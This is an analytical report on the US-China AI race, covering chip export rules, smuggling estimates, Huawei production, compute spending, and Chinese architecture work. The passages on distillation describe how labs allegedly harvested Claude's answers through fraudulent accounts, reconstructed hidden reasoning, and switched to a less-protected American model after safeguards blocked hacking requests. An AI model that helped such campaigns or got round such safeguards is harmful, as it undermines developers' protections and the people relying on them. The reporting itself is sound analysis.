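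By April, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom the newsletter AI Central cites. The newsletter says Beijing preferred to steer demand towards Chinese suppliers. In August there were reports that Beijing might relax its restrictions, but *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, still described successful shipments as highly uncertain.

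Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy H200s freely suggests that American policy alone doesn't determine how many chips China gets. If Beijing had wanted the best possible models in 2026, it would probably have let its companies buy every H200 they could. It seems to have accepted slower progress for a while in return for a stronger chip industry later.

Nvidia still had about 34 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28 per cent, according to Live Trading News. TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 per cent of the *high-end* market over the whole year. Both figures may be right if most of what Nvidia now sells in China is weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than $35 billion worth of one such product, the RTX PRO 5500, though these orders may not all be filled.

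### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total at the time. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China on the way to a legitimate buyer. The second starts with the number of dealers in China selling banned chips and how many each one sells. Both methods are meant to cover every smuggled chip, so their totals should agree. Epoch AI chose a range of plausible values for each unknown and ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random. The median was 530,000 for the missing-chip method and 700,000 for the dealer method, which is fairly close given how uncertain both are.

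Two cases account for about 90% of the chips known to be missing. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000. Neither allegation had been proved in court when Epoch AI wrote in April 2026, and some of the missing chips may not have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth arrived, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

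On the other hand, investigators miss a lot of smuggling. The true total is 1.25 times what they have found if they detect 80 per cent of it, and ten times if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI's middle guess is that they detect 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody has a good way to check this.

In China, where selling them is legal, smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

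### Renting chips abroad, and the November rule

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still use one over the internet. This was generally legal until November 2026 if the company was not on an American sanctions list and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. Training a model this way is much like training it in China. The developer sends its data and code to a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia, and retrieves the finished weights.

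Washington first addressed chips that Chinese companies owned abroad. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that this left the position of Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries unclear for about a year. Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that selling advanced chips to any company headquartered in China required a licence, wherever the chips were going. Data centres could keep using chips they already had, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). Chinese companies could also still rent chips from foreign companies.

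The rule that took effect on 19 November also covers rental. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

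With 750 chips running at the rate DeepSeek reported, repeating the V3 training run would take about five months. A run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations, the illustrative figure for Kimi K3, would take about two years. A company could rent up to the limit from each of several operators and use the chips to serve customers or run small experiments. But the limit applies jointly to data centres that share a workload, so a company could not avoid it by spreading one big training run across several sites.

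The rule has several other provisions that close likely gaps:

- It covers chips already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- It covers intermediaries that train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
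- If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know that they are prohibited ones (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns the industry about this).
- Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient is American and files monthly reports.

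Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* describes an exemption for systems that only recommend products, services or content and can't generate anything new. This could help ByteDance, which needs a lot of computing power to choose videos for TikTok's users, though it couldn't use those chips for its Seed models.

Under the rule, the Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case, so the restrictions could prove much looser or much stricter than they look. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

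### The delays reported in November

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times. Americans have accused it of training partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand, which the Chinese embassy calls entirely unfounded. People familiar with the company told Reuters what they expected to happen next:

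| Company | Forecast by unnamed sources | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Six months between major releases becomes 12 or more | Only if it loses all foreign computing power |
| Moonshot | Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027 | The same; one person's estimate |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later | New chip restrictions, on top of an existing delay |

Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 at six-month intervals, so K4 would normally arrive in January 2027. A delay until mid-2027 would double the interval, which is consistent with the first forecast. But both forecasts appear to come from the same person, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

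Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. This is the only delay so far, and the November rule had little to do with it. The rule had been in force for only days, and existing rental contracts were still in their 90-day grace period. One source said better American safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. Reuters' sources expect the rule to matter later, if it makes training harder for Z.ai to finish.

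The sources may have reasons to exaggerate the damage, or to play it down before Moonshot's possible share listing. Other reporting shows that companies are taking the rule seriously. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and Bloomberg found spare capacity in the region's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware.

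Moonshot has also been looking to rent chips in Europe. The November rule applies there too, so a large European contract would need a licence. Reuters' source said computing power available in China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose.

### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR in April 2026 and aimed to make 750,000 by the end of the year, according to AI Central. Live Trading News puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so reaching the target would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents. IFP expected all Chinese chipmakers together to produce about 986,000 in 2026. Besides Huawei, they include Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon.

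IFP's earlier estimates were lower. In the summer David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited an IFP forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026. A B300 does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so this is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's own target is near the top of that range. American production that year was about 6.9 million B300s, so even at the top of the range Huawei would have made little more than 2 per cent as much.

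Individual Chinese chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. Feith writes that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Tom's Hardware's figures show a similar gap between Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, which can do 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin, which can do 35 quadrillion. Rubin also has twice as much memory and reads it about five times as fast.

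Huawei can make up some of the difference by connecting many chips into one system, but this takes more electricity and more chips, which China struggles to make. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It uses older machines and has to print some layers several times, which causes more defects. Goldman Sachs estimated in August that about 23 per cent of SMIC's most advanced chips worked, compared with over 90 per cent at TSMC in Taiwan. At those rates, SMIC has to process about four times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working chips.

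Even so, the main obstacle may be high-bandwidth memory, which is probably scarcer than SMIC's manufacturing capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while a large increase in Ascend production would need 20,000 at most. Fast memory matters because an AI processor repeatedly fetches the model's parameters from memory, and if the memory is slow, the processor spends much of its time waiting. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and China's industry is just starting.

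A chip good enough to run a finished model may still be poor for training, which ties thousands of chips together for weeks. A fault in one can hold up all the others. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* warned in 2025 that Chinese chips often had defects and were spread among many developers, so few companies had enough in one place for a very large run. DeepSeek uses Huawei's chips to run V4 for users and is rewriting its software to depend less on Nvidia's. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, showing that a large training run on them is possible.

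### Money and electricity

Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres and equipment, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to spend about $102 billion. Live Trading News, which published these figures, also reports that Chinese spending was growing by more than 80 per cent a year and American spending by about 76 per cent. If both rates continued, the American companies would still be spending roughly seven times as much as the Chinese ones for years.

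Chinese companies also get less computing power for their money when they have to buy smuggled chips at a premium or use less powerful domestic ones. Cloud companies' spending is an imperfect guide to how much computing power AI developers have, because much of it goes on chips rented to other customers and it excludes spending by startups such as DeepSeek.

A rough calculation supports Qian's view that chips limit China's AI developers far more than electricity does. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included, so 4.6 million of them running all year would use about 56 terawatt-hours, while China generates around 10,000 a year. Even if Chinese chips needed three times as much electricity for the same work, they would use less than 2 per cent of the national supply. Individual sites can still run short of power.

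### Kaplan's challenge

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence that seems to weaken the case that computing power matters. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better training methods had accounted for most of the recent gains in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world when they came out.

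The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment that the word "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

Kaplan's claim fits badly with Anthropic's own paper from May, which argued for export controls partly on the grounds that most past gains came from using more compute. They can both be true if the balance between compute and other sources of progress has shifted recently. But Kaplan's claim is surprising from a company that wants tighter chip controls, which makes it more credible.

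About 40,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months at the rate DeepSeek achieved. That is less than 1 per cent of the chips that IFP thinks Chinese companies can use. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in April that China had abundant computing power for training a model like Mythos, and Transformer replied that Chinese companies would not want Nvidia's chips so badly if that were true. Kaplan's figure makes Huang's claim about a single training run more plausible. If Alibaba or ByteDance gathered enough good chips in one place, it could probably do a run as large as most of Anthropic's.

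But a developer needs compute for much more than the final training run. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million, or less than 2 per cent of that. The rest went on experiments, other training runs, infrastructure and serving customers. DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in all of 2026, which would cover Anthropic's spending at that rate for a little over six months.

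Experiments are the most important of these for the future, because researchers find better methods by trying them out. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish also said it remained an important basis for research, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find improvements faster than those with many.

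Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this idea into a mathematical model. They assumed that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and noted that both compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, slower growth in compute would slow progress in proportion. Because the model assumes that algorithms depend on compute, its results aren't evidence that they do.

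Better methods also spread, which helps developers that are behind. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for developers repeating what others have already done. If a Chinese developer had one-sixteenth of an American rival's training compute and got the full benefit of these improvements, it could match the American model after about 19 months on Epoch AI's figure, or eight to 12 months on MIRI's. Compute would then largely decide who reaches an ability first, but how soon others could follow would depend on how fast methods improve.

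The evidence so far suggests that Chinese companies can train very good models despite a shortage of chips, but that the shortage leaves them fewer chances to discover the methods that would put them ahead. They also have to divide their chips between research and customers, as DeepSeek's limits on free use and Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions showed.

### A leading model on Chinese chips

A model trained wholly on Chinese chips that matched the best American models of the day would be the clearest evidence against the importance of American chips. LongCat 2.0 was trained wholly on Chinese chips but does not match the best American models. The developer of such a model would have to say which chips it used for post-training and experiments as well as for the main run, because a company could develop its methods on rented Nvidia chips and then repeat the final step on Huawei chips.

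The November rule may provide a test sooner. Once the grace period ends in February 2027, Moonshot should suffer more than developers that train mainly on chips in China. If its releases slow down and theirs don't, renting chips abroad was important. If they all slow down, the safeguards against distillation are the more likely cause, because they affect every company that used American models' answers. If Kimi K4 still comes out in January, Moonshot may have finished training it before the grace period ended.

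## Whether the progress is their own: distillation and published research

American officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers have built much of their recent progress on answers harvested from American models. Chinese developers have also invented methods that researchers around the world now use. Both can be true, so the argument is mostly about how much of the progress came from each source and how far Chinese models would fall behind if the harvesting stopped.

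### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is an ordinary technique when a developer has permission. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used it for its open model Olmo 3, according to CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Remler's report.

Leading developers now improve their base models largely by reinforcement learning. They set a model a task, such as a hard mathematics problem, let it make many attempts and reward the successful ones. Most attempts at a hard task fail, so this uses a lot of compute. Distillation saves money because a developer that can copy another model's successful attempts skips much of the trial and error, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains.

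DeepSeek has measured the effect of distillation from its own models. Hindustan Times reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 compares two copies of a small, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was trained by reinforcement learning and solved 47 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the other was trained on R1's answers and solved 73 per cent. The report adds that going beyond existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

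A model learns less from another model's finished answers than from the reasoning that led to them, so American developers now hide most of their models' reasoning. This works well for mathematics problems whose answer is a single number, but less well for agents. ChinaTalk points out that when Claude edits a file or runs a test, it usually does so on the customer's machine, where the customer can record every action. The customer can then run the finished program to check that it works, and use the successful recordings as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training on these reconstructions dramatically improved other models.

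The stronger model can also serve as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Z.ai had Claude judge its models' answers and filter its training data. Judging work is often easier than producing it, so a model trained with a good grader could in principle become better than the grader.

### What it can't easily transfer

A base model is much harder to get through distillation. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2's base model. Long agent sessions would raise the total, but it would still be small. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* takes a similar view. It credits Chinese developers with strong base models of their own and argues that distillation mainly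 shortens the last, expensive stretch from there to a nearly leading model.

Training on Claude's answers also doesn't give a company data centres, or the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. But a company can ask Claude to help write that software. Anthropic says Alibaba did this and used Claude for research on model architectures. Using Claude this way isn't distillation, and better protection of Claude's reasoning wouldn't stop it.

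Distillation can't directly transfer abilities that the original model's answers don't show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests in July but completed none of the attacks on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of successful attacks. The British and American testers had switched off such filters on the American models, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

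The explanation is plausible but incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also much weaker at hacking than at mathematics, and a developer that spent less effort on hacking would show the same pattern. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on one of Anthropic's hacking tests only a month after K3's release. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai first tried to get hacking answers from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to another American company's best model, which Z.ai's staff thought was less well protected. Anthropic also reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. So a filter on one company's model slows this kind of transfer but doesn't reliably prevent it.

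### The accusations and the denials

The first accusations concerned OpenAI's models. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made its own accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026. It has since made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot, The Business Times reports.

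Anthropic published its first figures later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* puts Moonshot's total at more than 3.4 million exchanges. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

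Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
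| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, which the press has rounded to nearly 200 million. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so the two shouldn't be added. The totals are also a poor ranking because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The September report accuses two further companies without giving a count. It says that SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company, bought recorded conversations from resellers, and that MiniMax secretly set up its own reseller to collect them.

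Not all of these exchanges became training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, passed off Claude's replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which assessed the February accusations, called the effect of distillation very mixed and described most distillation as the rather benign use of one model to process and refine existing data.

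In July, Moonshot told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This denial is narrower than the accusations, since a company can change its architecture and also train on Claude's answers. China's embassy went further, calling the charges against Moonshot over both distillation and chips entirely unfounded, according to Live Trading News.

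### What outsiders can verify

The account records and request logs behind Anthropic's figures are private, so nobody outside the company can check whether it blamed the right developers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies said that six Chinese developers, including StepFun, had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies may have their own evidence or may have relied partly on evidence from American AI companies.

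Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these developers and wants tighter controls on them. But according to Hindustan Times, its defences might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, an expense that suggests it did not invent the problem.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve K3, but Anthropic's published account doesn't support the claim that the model was Fable. Anthropic describes the campaigns it attributed to Chinese companies as aimed at its Opus models, and says that the great majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in those ten days went to Opus.

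The models themselves provide weaker evidence. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and their writing measurably resembles that of American models. But the internet is full of those chatbots' text, and a developer can train on it without sending a request to Anthropic. The allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek served Claude's answers as their own also casts doubt on outside tests of their models. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during those ten days may have partly tested Claude. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't have this problem, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers.

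The best evidence from the Chinese side is Reuters' November reporting in The Business Times. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that safeguards against distillation had slowed it, and that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult to use. The source is anonymous, but if the account is right, distillation mattered enough to Moonshot that it sought other models to distill.

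### The estimate that distillation halves the lag

The most detailed estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), is that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of a 13-month American lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP derived the 13 months from the Americans' 16-fold advantage in compute and how abilities have grown with compute in the past.

The 13 months depend on how quickly "effective compute" grows. This means the compute that developers use multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. If a follower has the same methods and always has one-sixteenth of the compute, its lag is the time in which the leader's effective compute grows 16-fold:

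lag in months = 12 × ln(16) / ln(growth per year)

A lag of 13 months requires growth of 16^(12/13), or about 13-fold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the midpoint, 4.5, by 3 gives 13.5-fold a year, so IFP's figure was a reasonable starting point.

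The efficiency of methods is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold. The table keeps the growth of compute at 4.5-fold in every row except the first, and compares the resulting lag with an observed lag of 6.5 months.

| Assumed growth from compute × methods | Effective compute, per year | Lag from a 16-fold disadvantage | Left for distillation to explain |
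|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 | 8-fold | 16 months | 9.5 months |
| 4.5 × 3 | 13.5-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 4.5 × 6 | 27-fold | 10 months | 3.5 months |
| 4.5 × 30 | 135-fold | 7 months | Almost nothing |

The sixfold rate is Epoch AI's more recent estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, distillation explains about a third of the 10 months, and at the fastest rate it explains none of them. Training compute may also be growing more slowly than it was. If Kaplan is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, a doubling each year might be a more accurate estimate. Multiplying that by the sixfold rate gives 12-fold growth a year, which again gives an answer of 13 months.

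The estimated effect of distillation also depends on the compute ratio. IFP's own August report used a roughly tenfold American advantage and a lead of about eight months. It added that countering distillation could lengthen the lead by about seven months, a figure it took from an American industry estimate. But if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of only 11 months, so distillation would account for only the three-month difference. For compute alone to explain a lead of 15 months, effective compute would have to grow just over sixfold a year. The tenfold and 16-fold ratios compare different things, but they lead to quite different estimates of how much distillation shortens the lead.

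IFP checked its figure of 6.5 months against the limited evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. The models taught in those experiments were small, so the results provide little evidence of how much a model the size of Kimi K3 learns from Claude. IFP's August report says that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to its American teacher, the less it benefits, so the largest Chinese models may gain more than the experiments suggest.

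Followers have other advantages too. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Training datasets and practice tasks that American developers buy at a premium often go on sale months later for much less. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. It also notes that several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own.

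Some of these effects work in the other direction. The formula assumes that Chinese developers learn every efficiency improvement as soon as the Americans do. If they learned each one six months late, and methods improved threefold a year, the lag from compute would be about two and a half months longer, leaving more for distillation to explain.

"About half" is therefore a reasonable central guess, though anything from almost none to about 60 per cent is defensible. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, largely agrees with IFP and says the gap could almost double without distillation. The estimate shows that distillation may matter a great deal, but it is too uncertain for Washington to count on another six months' lead if distillation stopped.

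### DeepSeek's changes to the architecture

Chinese developers publish far more about how they build models than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Readers can see from their technical reports what they added to other people's ideas.

Google researchers showed in 2017 that a language model could contain many experts and use only a few for each token. In January 2024 DeepSeek proposed dividing the experts more finely. If a layer has 16 experts and uses two for each token, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four smaller ones and the layer uses eight of the 64, the amount of arithmetic is the same but there are more than 4 billion possible combinations, so each expert can specialise more. DeepSeek also had every token use certain shared experts, so that the others don't all have to learn the same basic knowledge. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have one shared expert and 256 specialised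 ones, and each token uses the shared expert and eight of the others.

Without correction, a model tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, and the chips that hold them become a bottleneck. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty during training, which made the model slightly worse. In V3, DeepSeek instead slightly adjusts the scores used to choose experts, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones. The adjustment doesn't affect how much weight the model gives to a chosen expert's output.

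Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. The model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. A conventional version of V3 would have 128 attention heads, each storing a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model in May 2024, stores 576 numbers instead, or 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 form a compressed list from which the model can recover all the keys and values, and the other 64 record the token's position.

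In V3, which has 61 layers, a 100,000-token conversation stored at two bytes per number would take up 400 gigabytes with the conventional method and seven gigabytes with DeepSeek's. The H800 chips that DeepSeek trained on have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many developers already used a simpler method from Google, in which several attention heads share keys and values. With eight shared sets, that method would still need between three and four times as much memory as DeepSeek's.

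Compression reduces the memory needed, but the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in an experimental version of V3 in September 2025, first runs a small scoring step over the earlier tokens and then applies full attention only to the 2,048 that score highest, which is 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token text. The scoring step still covers every earlier token, so the total saving in computation is smaller than that percentage suggests, but DeepSeek was able to cut its prices by more than half.

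V4 goes further by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge small groups and then select the most relevant ones, while others merge much larger groups and read all of them. DeepSeek reports that at a length of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of the stored memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. This helps to explain the very low cost of long agent tasks in the British tests.

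DeepSeek had good reason to work on efficiency because the H800 has slower connections between chips than the H100. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* connects DeepSeek's design choices to that limit. For V3, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and limited how many machines each token could be sent to, which is engineering it could not have obtained from an American model's answers.

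### Learning without a teacher

DeepSeek's most influential contribution is probably group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning from a February 2024 paper on mathematics that uses fewer computing resources than the usual method. The usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, also trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO removes the need for this second model by having the first answer the same question several times and comparing the answers.

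For each answer i with reward rᵢ, the method calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

- The mean is 0.25.
- The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.
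- The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73.
- Each wrong answer's advantage is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

Training then makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers, with a cap on how far any one update can go. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need questions that their model answers correctly only some of the time.

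One of the method's known faults is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or right. If one answer in 64 is correct, its advantage is almost eight, compared with one when half are correct. Other Chinese teams soon proposed fixes. In March 2025 researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua published a modified version with its code and data. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had used and, in half as many training steps, reached 50 per cent on the same mathematics competition, compared with DeepSeek's 47. Alibaba published another variant for Qwen3 that summer.

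DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from a base model without showing it any worked examples. A program checked whether each answer was right, and the model received almost no other guidance. Its score on the competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This matters for the distillation debate because R1-Zero did not learn from any other model's outputs during this training.

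*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 after review by eight specialists, which was unusual for a major language model. DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some containing AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but that other teams' replications suggested the method was good enough not to need them. Reviewers can judge whether a method works but can't audit all of a company's training data. The review also concerns DeepSeek's work as of January 2025, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of what the company did in July 2026.

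### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot had published several of its own changes to model design and training before it credited K3's performance to new architecture. For Kimi K2, it adapted Muon, a training method developed by an American researcher, to work reliably on a very large model. In October 2025, its Kimi Linear paper described a model in which three out of every four layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of storing entries for every earlier token. Moonshot reported that this cut the memory needed for long texts by up to 75 per cent.

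In a March 2026 paper, Moonshot changed how a model's layers pass on their results. Normally each layer receives the sum of what the earlier layers produced. Moonshot let the model learn how much weight to give each earlier layer, and reported that this matched a standard model trained with 1.25 times the compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that gain is worth about one month. A developer would need about a dozen such gains, all unknown to its rivals, to make up for a 16-fold shortage of compute. So Moonshot's architecture can be original, as it claims, without explaining how K3 came so close to the American models.

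Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came entirely from post-training, the stage where distillation helps most. Anthropic says Z.ai was harvesting answers from American models in the weeks before the release. Post-training can involve a lot of original work, such as designing tasks and checking answers, but Z.ai's statement is not evidence that it did without American help. For GLM-5.4, Z.ai instead credits a new design that it says lets a 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times.

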